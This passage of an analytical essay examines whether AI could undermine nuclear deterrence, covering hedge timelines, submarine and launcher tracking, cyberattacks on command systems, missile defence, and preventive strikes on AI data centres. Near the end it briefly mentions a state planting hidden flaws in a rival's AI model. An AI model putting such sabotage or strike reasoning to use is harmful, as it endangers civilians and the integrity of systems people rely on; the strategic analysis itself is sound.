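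In the earlier calculation, if a shield stops 90 per cent of warheads, the chance that no warhead from 300 silos gets through rises to 34 per cent. China would need nearly 1,300 silos to bring that chance below 1 per cent. Putting three warheads on each missile would be cheaper and would cut it to about 5 per cent, but the larger arsenal could become an argument for a larger shield.

China was only part of the reason for this. The United States was already replacing its missiles and submarines before anyone found the silo fields, and it also has Russia and North Korea to consider. But the silos gave supporters of new weapons a strong argument. Cunningham and Fravel had warned in 2015 that China's ambiguity over no first use might encourage American counterforce plans and draw China into the arms race it hoped to avoid. The silos probably did more to produce that result than the ambiguity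 did.

China has not agreed to negotiate limits so far. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks. Trump planned to press for reductions when he met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian news site, reported afterwards that Xi had not accepted Trump's call to join. China has little reason to accept a limit while it holds about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, and CSIS expects it to wait until its forces are both larger and better.

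Some American responses would be less likely to prompt China to build more missiles. Defense Priorities recommends that the United States focus its nuclear modernisation on survivability, and pursue dialogue and crisis management. CSIS suggests better protection for bombers, and short-range interceptors that could defend American missile silos but not cities. Neither would stop a Chinese warhead aimed at Los Angeles, so China would not need more missiles to reach the city.

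## Whether a threatened state would have time to hedge

New silos or submarines protect a state only if they are ready before the threat is. The United States, the Soviet Union and China took years to build their main hedges, and the weapons they feared also took years to arrive. If AI let a rival develop a disarming capability much faster, a state might know what protection it needed and still get it too late.

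### How long past hedges took

The starting dates below are a mix of government decisions, early proposals and first launches, so the times are rough. The dates for missile-warning radar and Soviet warning satellites come from *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

| Hedge | Start | In service | Time taken |
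|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers on ground alert | Plan by 1956 | October 1957, reaching a third of the force in May 1960 | 1 year to begin, 4 to finish |
| American missile-warning radar | After Sputnik, October 1957 | 1961 | About 4 years |
| Arctic radar against bombers | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years |
| American missile submarines | February 1955 | November 1960 | Nearly 6 years |
| American missiles in silos | Studies from 1954 | 1962 | 8 years |
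| Soviet SS-25 mobile missile | 1977 | 1985 | 8 years |
| Soviet warning satellites | First launch in the early 1970s | 1982 | About 10 years |
| Perimeter | August 1974 | January 1985 | Over 10 years |
| Chinese silo fields | Size of force decided 2015–16, digging from March 2020 | First missiles in 2023 | 3 years from the start of digging, 7 or 8 from the decision |

Not all of these states were working as fast as they could. A government can also make more of what it already produces faster than it can develop a new design. China added about 400 warheads between 2020 and the end of 2024, while Soviet engineers spent a decade on Perimeter. A reasonable guess is three to five years for more silos and warheads, and six to ten for a new kind of submarine or command system.

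States sometimes faced the threat before they had protected their deterrent. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went on duty more than a year after the United States deployed the first Pershing II, and China's missiles stayed vulnerable for decades.

### Quick hedges and their risks

A state that cannot wait years can change how it uses the forces it has.

| Quick hedge | What it needs | Risk it adds |
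|---|---|---|
| Sending missile trucks, submarines and bombers away from their bases | Trained crews and places to hide | The rival may think an attack is coming |
| Decoys, and netting over roads | Cheap materials | The rival may count decoys as real weapons and build more of its own |
| Driving launchers faster and using the radio less | New orders to crews | Road accidents, and crews who miss an order to stop |
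| Launch on warning | Working sensors, and warheads already on missiles | A launch on a false alarm |
| Letting local commanders launch | Codes or keys in local hands | An unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Automatic retaliation | Sensors, links to the missiles and a way to cancel | A launch caused by a technical fault |

Some hedges take longer than they seem to. The American bomber force needed two and a half years to go from its first ground alert to keeping a third of its aircraft on alert, and China would have to take its warheads out of storage before it could launch on warning.

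Launch on warning has also come close to disaster in the United States. Pimpale recounts that in 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. American planners had recognised the danger twenty years earlier, when the National Security Council's planning board recommended waiting to launch until a bomb had exploded, since nobody can recall a missile.

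Automatic retaliation could be worse. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine frightened states rigging their arsenals to launch unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If the system needed a code every hour, and each code had a one-in-a-million chance of not getting through, the chance of at least one failure among a year's 8,760 codes would be nearly 1 per cent. Engineers could make the system wait for several missed codes before launching, but that would give an attacker longer to destroy it.

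*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. An AI that watched for missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. An officer in Petrov's position might trust such a system over his own judgment. The same article argues that there is reason for hope because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation and armed forces want equipment that works. But North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

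### Comparing the speeds

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Winter-Levy said the critical question was whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A simple sum makes this more precise:

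Years exposed = D + H − B

The threatened state's hedge is ready in time if D + H is no more than B, where B is how long the leading state takes to make its new capability usable, D is how long the threatened state takes to notice, and H is how long its hedge takes after that.

Pimpale estimates B at two to five years, starting when one state has a large enough lead in AI, which he places in the mid-2030s. Suppose the other state notices after six months and needs three to five years to build more silos. If B is two years, that state is exposed for between one and a half and three and a half years. If B is five years, the silos are ready in time or at most six months late. Pimpale's range therefore allows for anything from a dangerous gap to almost none.

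Pimpale and the two sceptics, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, divide the problem in much the same way. An attacker can find and destroy the weapons, disable the command system, or intercept the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani treat these as three separate ways to undermine a second strike, while Pimpale thinks an attacker would need to make progress on all three at once.

### Finding and destroying the forces

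Software could help most where a state already has information that nobody has time to study. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its missile trucks in public, which gives engineers pictures to train image-recognition software.

Better software would be especially useful to a state that already has fast missiles. The missile truck in the earlier example could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres by the time an intercontinental missile arrived. Pimpale points out in AI Frontiers that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. The truck would have moved less than 7 km by then, which would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres. The attacker would still need a recent sighting of every truck, and constant coverage would require many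 more satellites. Pimpale expects the first satellite of a planned American radar constellation to launch in 2028.

Software would help much less with finding submarines unless there were also new sensors. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are quiet compared with the ocean around them. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, lasers that could reach 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine once found. Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have poor endurance, that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number, and that a rival could sabotage sensors near its own coast. The rival could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

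The Cold War is a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Winter-Levy says the United States still could never have disarmed it with a first strike, because that would have required destroying every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same time.

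The search is much easier in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and most missile trucks are in their garages. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. He cites a 2006 study in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press counted 799 targets in Russia at a low level of alert and calculated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. That is far more than the United States now deploys, though Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles would reduce the number needed. With some warning, Russia could spoil such a plan within days by dispersing its trucks and sending more submarines to sea.

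### Geist's doubts about perfect surveillance

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that more data will not let an attacker find everything. One reason, according to Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is that the data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. Analysts need a theory about which reports to ignore, and they cannot get it from the reports themselves.

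The other reason is computational complexity, meaning how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose analysts have 100 sightings, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a computer checking a trillion a second would need roughly 40 billion years to check them all. If the analysts can judge each sighting separately, they need only 100 answers. The problem becomes hard when they can't judge one sighting without considering many others, and a clever defender would try to create that situation.

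Lin admires the argument but notes that it applies to the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with far less work. Such an answer would be very useful in a conventional battle, but in a nuclear first strike, one that located 95 of 100 launchers would leave five able to retaliate.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review (Karadeniz, 2025), describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. The defender has an advantage because it can test its tricks against its own forces in simulations, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which tricks it will meet.

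The record of past predictions of perfect surveillance supports Geist's caution. In 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogelman, forecast that militaries would become able to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface during the first quarter of the 21st century. That period is over, but in Ukraine both armies have used large numbers of decoys to make each other waste ammunition.

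A state far behind in AI might struggle to fool a rival that was far ahead. Pimpale expects the leader to overcome each new countermeasure faster than its rival can invent another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer that many countermeasures do not need advanced technology. If netting hides a road from a satellite's cameras, better software cannot recover what the cameras never recorded, though a different sensor might detect what is under the netting.

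### Disabling command

An attack using only software could do more harm to command systems than to any other part of a nuclear deterrent. Before a state can launch on warning, its sensors have to detect the attack, its leaders have to decide, and their orders have to reach the crews. Pimpale notes that an attacker only has to delay one of these steps long enough to catch the missiles on the ground. He thinks an AI is unlikely to take over a warning system outright. But Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, has shown that AI can find software flaws, and an attacker might use such flaws to confuse the system or make officers doubt it.

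Winter-Levy agrees that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter here. His main objection is that the attacker cannot test its program on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake a test for the start of a war. The attacker would also have many systems to disable. Lalwani counts more than 150 in the American nuclear command network, and Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, counts more than 250.

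Some command posts are about 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. A cyberattack would therefore mostly delay retaliation, and the attacker would have to use that time to find and destroy the weapons.

An AI might find a serious flaw in days, while a new command system takes years to build. The defender can also repair a flaw quickly, but only if it knows the flaw exists. Its best protection is probably something it can arrange in advance without computers, such as Britain's letters of last resort. The letters carry a risk too, because a commander who lost radio contact for an ordinary reason could wrongly conclude that his country had been destroyed.

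### Intercepting what survives

Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme workable, because any search for hidden weapons will miss a few. He says the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target.

Suppose eleven missiles with one warhead each survive a first strike, as in the earlier calculation for 300 silos. The United States, defending its mainland with 44 interceptors, could fire four at each warhead. Each warhead would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting past all four, and the defence would have a 63 per cent chance of stopping all eleven. If each missile also released four decoys that looked exactly like warheads, the 44 interceptors would face 55 objects, and on average about six warheads would get through. With 88 interceptors, about three would.

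Software that could reliably tell warheads from decoys would bring the average back below one without any new interceptors. This is probably the most that software alone could do for missile defence. But the software would have to learn what the decoys look like, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have good reason to hide this. They could alter their missile tests to mislead it, and they could put more real warheads on each missile.

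A larger shield would need factories and rockets. Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground, and allows three to five years to build them. The leading state would have to launch about 68 interceptors a day to put the orbital ones in place within four years. Pimpale considers production the main technical uncertainty, because much of manufacturing depends on practical knowledge that AI may not be able to replace. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

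Other states would see the attacker deploying interceptors and would have time to respond. China tripled its arsenal in about three to five years without leading in AI. The attacker would therefore find it hard to combine surprise with a good shield. If it relied on secret software alone, it would have little protection against the missiles it failed to destroy.

### Whether AI would make the weapons cheap

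Pimpale answers that the laggard's response would cost too much. He predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, because most of the cost of aerospace work goes on engineers and administrators. As evidence he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and just over 20 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the product.

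If AI cut the first two categories by 90 per cent and left the third unchanged, total costs would fall by between 44 and 62 per cent, far short of a tenfold reduction. Pimpale replies that some factory costs include office work, and that expensive parts can have cheap components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may be worth only a few thousand. Even so, a tenfold reduction looks difficult without automating much of the factory.

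Pimpale's example of how AI could reverse the balance needs an even bigger fall in cost. He supposes that the $10 million interceptor in his earlier comparison would cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction.

### What the pace of AI shows

AI is improving faster than Pimpale assumed. He wrote that AI systems in 2026 could do tasks that take a person one hour, with 80 per cent reliability, and expected them to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. He used a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that this measure doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, going from one hour to three working days (24 hours) would take about 19 months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's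 current tasks.

These gains do not show how soon a military could field a new weapon. An 80 per cent success rate can be very useful in programming, where someone can check the result and try again, but it would be disastrous in a first strike. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces have to test new technology, rewrite their doctrine and change how they work, which usually takes much longer than the breakthrough.

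Faster design also leaves the other stages of a project about as long as before, which limits how much time it can save overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Pimpale accepts that it applies here. Suppose a satellite programme takes ten years, six for design and paperwork and four for manufacturing, flight tests and launches. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the programme still takes 4.6 years. Even if design and paperwork took no time, the programme would take four years.

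Pimpale puts the American lead over Chinese models at about seven months. If it stayed there, Chinese engineers would have similar tools long before the United States could finish a project lasting two to five years. Ideas leak when researchers change jobs, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its model. But Pimpale expects the lead to grow if AI speeds up AI research or if governments impose strict secrecy. He expects Russia to be in a weaker position than China, relying on freely available models several years behind the best.

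### Whether anyone would notice

In 1949 the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test within days, because aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust. Some senior officials refused to believe the evidence until they saw more. Missile deployments became harder to hide once satellites could photograph them, and researchers found China's silo fields about a year after digging began.

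Modern War Institute doubts that any equivalent of those filters will exist for superintelligence. Even the state that built it might not be sure when it had crossed the threshold. Winter-Levy raises the narrower problem that other states might not find out if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing information it already collects. In the earlier sum, D could then be longer than B, and the threatened state would be exposed before it had begun to hedge.

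A state can also wrongly fear that a rival has a hidden advantage. After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By late 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States had responded to its mistaken fear by hedging rather than starting a war.

Photographs cannot show how well a program finds submarines, though they could settle the argument about Soviet missiles. Pimpale suggests that AI inspectors could examine a rival's secret projects and then have their memories erased. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors, and the leading one would have to let them in.

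Without inspection, a little evidence could move a government from hedging to striking. Suppose its leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival can secretly defeat their deterrent, and a 50 per cent chance that the rival would use that capability if it had it. That makes p 0.05 in the earlier comparison of striking and hedging. A defector then reports that the capability exists, and analysts judge that such a report is four times as likely if the capability exists as if it does not. The chance that it exists rises to 31 per cent and p rises to about 0.15, just above the 0.13 threshold at which a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success became the better choice.

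Few states that were behind in AI could carry out a strike that reliable. Their leaders would more likely disperse their missiles and shorten the launch procedure. The rival would probably notice the missiles moving and, not knowing what the defector had said, might take this as preparation for an attack.

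## Whether an AI project is a more tempting target than an arsenal

The United States, the Soviet Union and China all held back from attacking rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Those cases may make states look more restrained than they are, because they leave out the rivals that were safest to attack. States have been bolder towards countries still trying to build a bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

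An AI project resembles an unfinished bomb programme because a rival can attack it before it produces anything dangerous. But the most advanced projects are in the United States and China, which can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Attacks made and attacks considered

The table covers three programmes that states attacked and two occasions when a state considered attacking China's programme and refrained.

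| | Target's power to retaliate | Expected delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel attacks Iraq, 1981 | Little: at war with Iran, with no missiles able to hit Israeli cities | Three to five years | No retaliation at the time, then a larger secret programme |
| Israel attacks Syria, 2007 | Missiles and chemical weapons | No public estimate | No retaliation and no known second reactor |
| Israel and the United States attack Iran, 2025 | A large force of missiles and drones | Estimates from a few months to two years | Missile attacks on Israel, missing uranium, new fighting in 2026 |
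| United States considers attacking China, 1963–64 | A very large army, but no nuclear weapons | Perhaps four or five years | China tests its first bomb in October 1964 |
| Soviet Union considers attacking China, 1969 | About 50 nuclear weapons | "Decades", according to a Soviet diplomat | Border talks, and more Chinese missiles |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had loaded any fuel, and France, which had supplied the reactor, never rebuilt it. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, later wrote that their briefers had told them to expect the raid to delay Iraq's programme by three to five years. The raid looked like a complete success at first, but Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that such attacks can drive a weapons programme underground and give the outside world a false sense of security. American planners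 had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in 1991, and UN inspectors later identified more than twenty.

Syria did not retaliate in 2007, although it had better means of doing so than Iraq had in 1981. Israel made this easier by refusing to confirm the raid until 2018. The Syrian government denied that it had been building a reactor and cleared the site, so it had no public defeat to avenge. President George W. Bush had earlier turned down an Israeli request to bomb the reactor, because American intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria also had a weapons programme. Israel had much the same evidence but felt far more threatened by the reactor.

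Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and missile forces from 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Iran retaliated by firing more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and a few at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. American intelligence analysts estimated early on that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

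China was a harder target than Iraq or Syria, even before it had a bomb. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action, and he showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that an attack would delay the programme by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risk. That September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

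They might also have hit the wrong places. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that it used enriched uranium, from a plant they had not thought was ready.

Five years later the Soviet Union was more threatening towards China, which by then had nuclear weapons. After border clashes in March 1969, the Soviet diplomat Boris Davydov asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. Washington gave him no encouragement. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant it or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, the month border talks began.

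### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for a pattern in every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked a nuclear program, or seriously considered an attack and decided against it. They explain on the political science website Good Authority that they included both wartime attacks, such as Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, and peacetime ones, such as Osirak.

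They found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they saw the other country's acquisition of nuclear weapons as a grave threat. Past violent conflict between the two, sharply different foreign policy interests and a highly autocratic government in the country building the bomb all made this more likely. The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is unlikely to be chance but could be weak or very strong. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the theory on new cases. Syria and Iran, both attacked after the data end, fit the pattern well.

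Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is only weak evidence against the view that retaliation keeps the peace, because almost all the countries whose facilities were bombed lacked nuclear weapons. The data therefore mostly cover milder kinds of retaliation, and a government that would risk Iraqi air raids might not risk a hydrogen bomb. Iraq did fire missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, even though Israel had nuclear weapons, but by then Iraq was already under heavy American attack.

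The three main cases therefore make states look more peaceful than they are, though perhaps not by much. Most countries that tried to build nuclear weapons never had their facilities attacked, and the United States decided against attacking China in 1964, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Israel also began all three of the recent campaigns in the table. It is a small country with an unusual fear of being destroyed, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how the United States or China would act.

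If the same pattern held for AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would fit it better than a Chinese attack on an American one, because of the two countries, only China has a highly autocratic government. But the United States and Israel carried out many of the recorded attacks, so the pattern may reflect which governments worry democracies rather than which ones worry a state like China.

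### How an AI project differs from a reactor

Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, where only a very aggressive enemy would strike them. However, the two countries' nuclear weapons are less useful for deterring small attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to attack bombers on airfields there, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose than a state at peace.

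Data centres abroad have less protection. Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles during its 2026 conflict with the United States, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened Stargate, a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. These wartime attacks and threats show that a state may be willing to attack an American company's computers in a third country, although Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building AGI.

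Unlike a reactor, an AI model may survive the bombing of the data centre where it was trained. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, and its owner could keep copies in several countries. Losing the data centre would still do harm, because without enough chips the owner could not run many copies or train a successor. But an attack would achieve much more before training finished than afterwards. Israel also had a reason to strike Osirak early, since bombing a reactor in operation would have spread radioactive material. Osirak was visibly still under construction, whereas a rival might not know how close a training run was to completion.

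Probably the strongest reason to think an AI project could be a more tempting target than a bomb programme is that even a short delay could matter. If the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, as Pimpale estimated, a six-month delay would nearly eliminate the lead, whereas hardly anyone would bomb a reactor to gain six months. But the attacker would need to avoid losing as much time itself, and its own data centres would be an obvious target for retaliation.

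Some attacks on AI would also be easier to deny than an air raid. States have tried deniable attacks on nuclear programmes too. A computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009–10. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal may also have small effects.

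An attacker could repeat these attacks, but that would make them harder to hide. Suppose the victim has a 30 per cent chance of identifying the attacker each time, and a 20 per cent chance of retaliating if it does. The chance of retaliation for one attack is 6 per cent, just below the 7 per cent at which sabotage stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. After five attacks, the chance that the victim has identified the attacker at least once is 83 per cent, and the chance of retaliation is about 17 per cent, even if the victim decides only once whether to respond.

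The attacker would also struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. After the 2025 strikes, American agencies could photograph the craters but still disagreed about whether Iran had been set back months or years. A state that attacked an AI project would not know how many copies of a model survived or whether the staff had resumed work elsewhere. The victim could be uncertain too. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or falsely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to rely on it for military work. But if China could not confirm the effect, it would still have to plan for a working American system.

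### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. Drawing on three scenarios in which pressure to attack could lead to war, they concluded that the absolute probability was low. But they thought a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than a war to prevent one.

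In this analysis, the risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, says the AI race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who explain to a government what AGI might do can therefore help it prepare, but they may also make it more willing to attack.

The country with AGI may be more likely to attack than the country without it, even though the laggard has more to fear. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess what AGI will do and attack a rival that is ahead of it. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have used it to build better weapons and defences. In the earlier calculation for sabotage, its attack would have a higher chance of success, q, and perhaps a lower chance of retaliation, r. It would also know that its advantage would disappear once the rival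 caught up.

The nuclear record is mixed. Israel is the only country in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran helped to preserve that regional monopoly. The United States had a worldwide monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. One difference is that the Soviet Union could have retaliated with its huge army next to Western Europe, while Iraq and Syria had little with which to punish Israel. China is more like the Soviet Union in this respect because it has a nuclear arsenal.

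A finding that war is unlikely does not rule out a smaller attack. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash wrote more broadly of preventive military action. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places them at the least worried end of published views on preventive conflict, and the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction at the most worried end.

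### Whether China would attack an American project

Delaney falls in between, with an overall estimate of one in four that combines three judgments. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay the United States by six months and, after such an attack, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

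The first two figures multiply to 42 per cent, so he thinks an effective Chinese attack is a little less likely than not. The figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States carries on, which would be the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's judgments, and he treats them as largely independent even though China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong response. They cover cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, which may be why he sounds much more worried than Burdette and Demelash, who estimated the chance of war.

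He expects an attack mainly because China could not hold the United States to a promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Nobody could enforce such a promise once the United States was strong enough to do as it liked. Delaney suggests that developers could instruct the AI itself to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would agree to such strict limits.

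Even if the United States became powerful enough to defeat China, it might leave China alone. Delaney distinguishes between being able to win and being able to win while losing almost nothing. A confrontation could use up resources that the United States would rather spend on its own growth, and a few surviving Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities.

Delaney thinks that if China did act, starting with small attacks would show Washington how serious it was and leave time to negotiate. But China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, so American leaders might think it was bluffing again. Delaney also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A state already at war would have faced much of the political fallout from attacking, which is one reason wartime raids on nuclear sites have been fairly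 common.

China might also hold back because it hopes to copy American work. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may expect to put AGI to better use than the Americans would, and may doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues more generally that countries competing over AI have far less clarity about the rules than nuclear rivals had during the Cold War.

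### American plans for Chinese data centres

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers the reverse case, in which China is about to reach AGI first. His *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

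In passages that caused an outcry, quoted by TechRadar, Stokes wrote that the United States could try to sabotage the leading state's system, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He described missiles and bombs as the final option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He recommended a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, along with preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, although TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China.

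At an event about the report, Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Collecting that intelligence may be harder than carrying out the strike. If AGI has no visible starting point, one agency could tell a president that China had it while another said China was years away.

Other parts of the report weaken the case for an attack. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to be turned into wealth, weapons or influence, and some of those efforts might fail. If he is right, the United States would have time to respond after China developed AGI, and less reason to start a war beforehand. He also recommends diplomatic channels on AI with China, whose leader discussed the subject with President Trump in May 2026.

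The report alarmed the state-run Global Times, whose article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. The newspaper also noted that the think tank's founders included Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, and feared that the idea could become policy. Truman's government dealt with a similar problem in 1950 by disowning officials who talked about preventive war. Disowning Stokes would be less effective, because he no longer works for the government and Chinese officials already doubt that he is independent of it.

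### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller starts from the attacker's choice and sorts the possible responses into three kinds. A state can make attacks less likely to work, threaten to punish them, or make peace more attractive. Each changes a different number in the earlier calculation for sabotage. The table uses the earlier example, in which the attacker had a poor hedge and sabotage was the better choice.

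| Approach | What it changes | Value in the example | Sabotage stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | q, the chance that sabotage works | 0.6 | Below 0.35 |
| Threaten and respond | r, the chance of retaliation | 0.02 | Above 0.07 |
| Reassure and reward | p, the chance that the attacker's hedge fails and its rival takes advantage | 0.2 | Below about 0.12 |

Protection includes hardening, concealment, active defences and spare capacity. Data centres are hard to protect because, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out, their size and heat make them difficult to put underground. The number of targets helps the defender, since Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make the American AI industry more resilient is also a form of protection.

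Mueller adds that protection deters only if the attacker stands to lose something by trying. With a covert attack, the attacker's other losses might be 0.5 instead of 5, and the chance of provoking retaliation one in a thousand. In the example, the attack would then be worth attempting with only a 3 per cent chance of success, so protection alone would have to be almost perfect to deter it.

Mueller's first approach can also include attacking the enemy's means of attack before it uses them. This would probably be a mistake for either country, because the other would see it as the aggression it feared.

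Threats work best against large attacks. An enemy could not cripple the American AI industry with a few small attacks, and anything bigger might lead to war with the United States. Small attacks are harder to deter because a nuclear response would be out of proportion. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly give up its industry to destroy its rival's better one. Clear red lines make a threat more believable, but the enemy also learns from them how far it can safely go. Better ways of identifying the attacker strengthen deterrence in all these cases, and Mueller sees no drawback to them.

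The last approach is to make the rival less afraid of losing the race. Mueller mentions joint research, openness about AI programmes and even deliberately leaving some facilities vulnerable. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because peace looked worse. He thinks rewards work better if they continue only while the other side behaves well.

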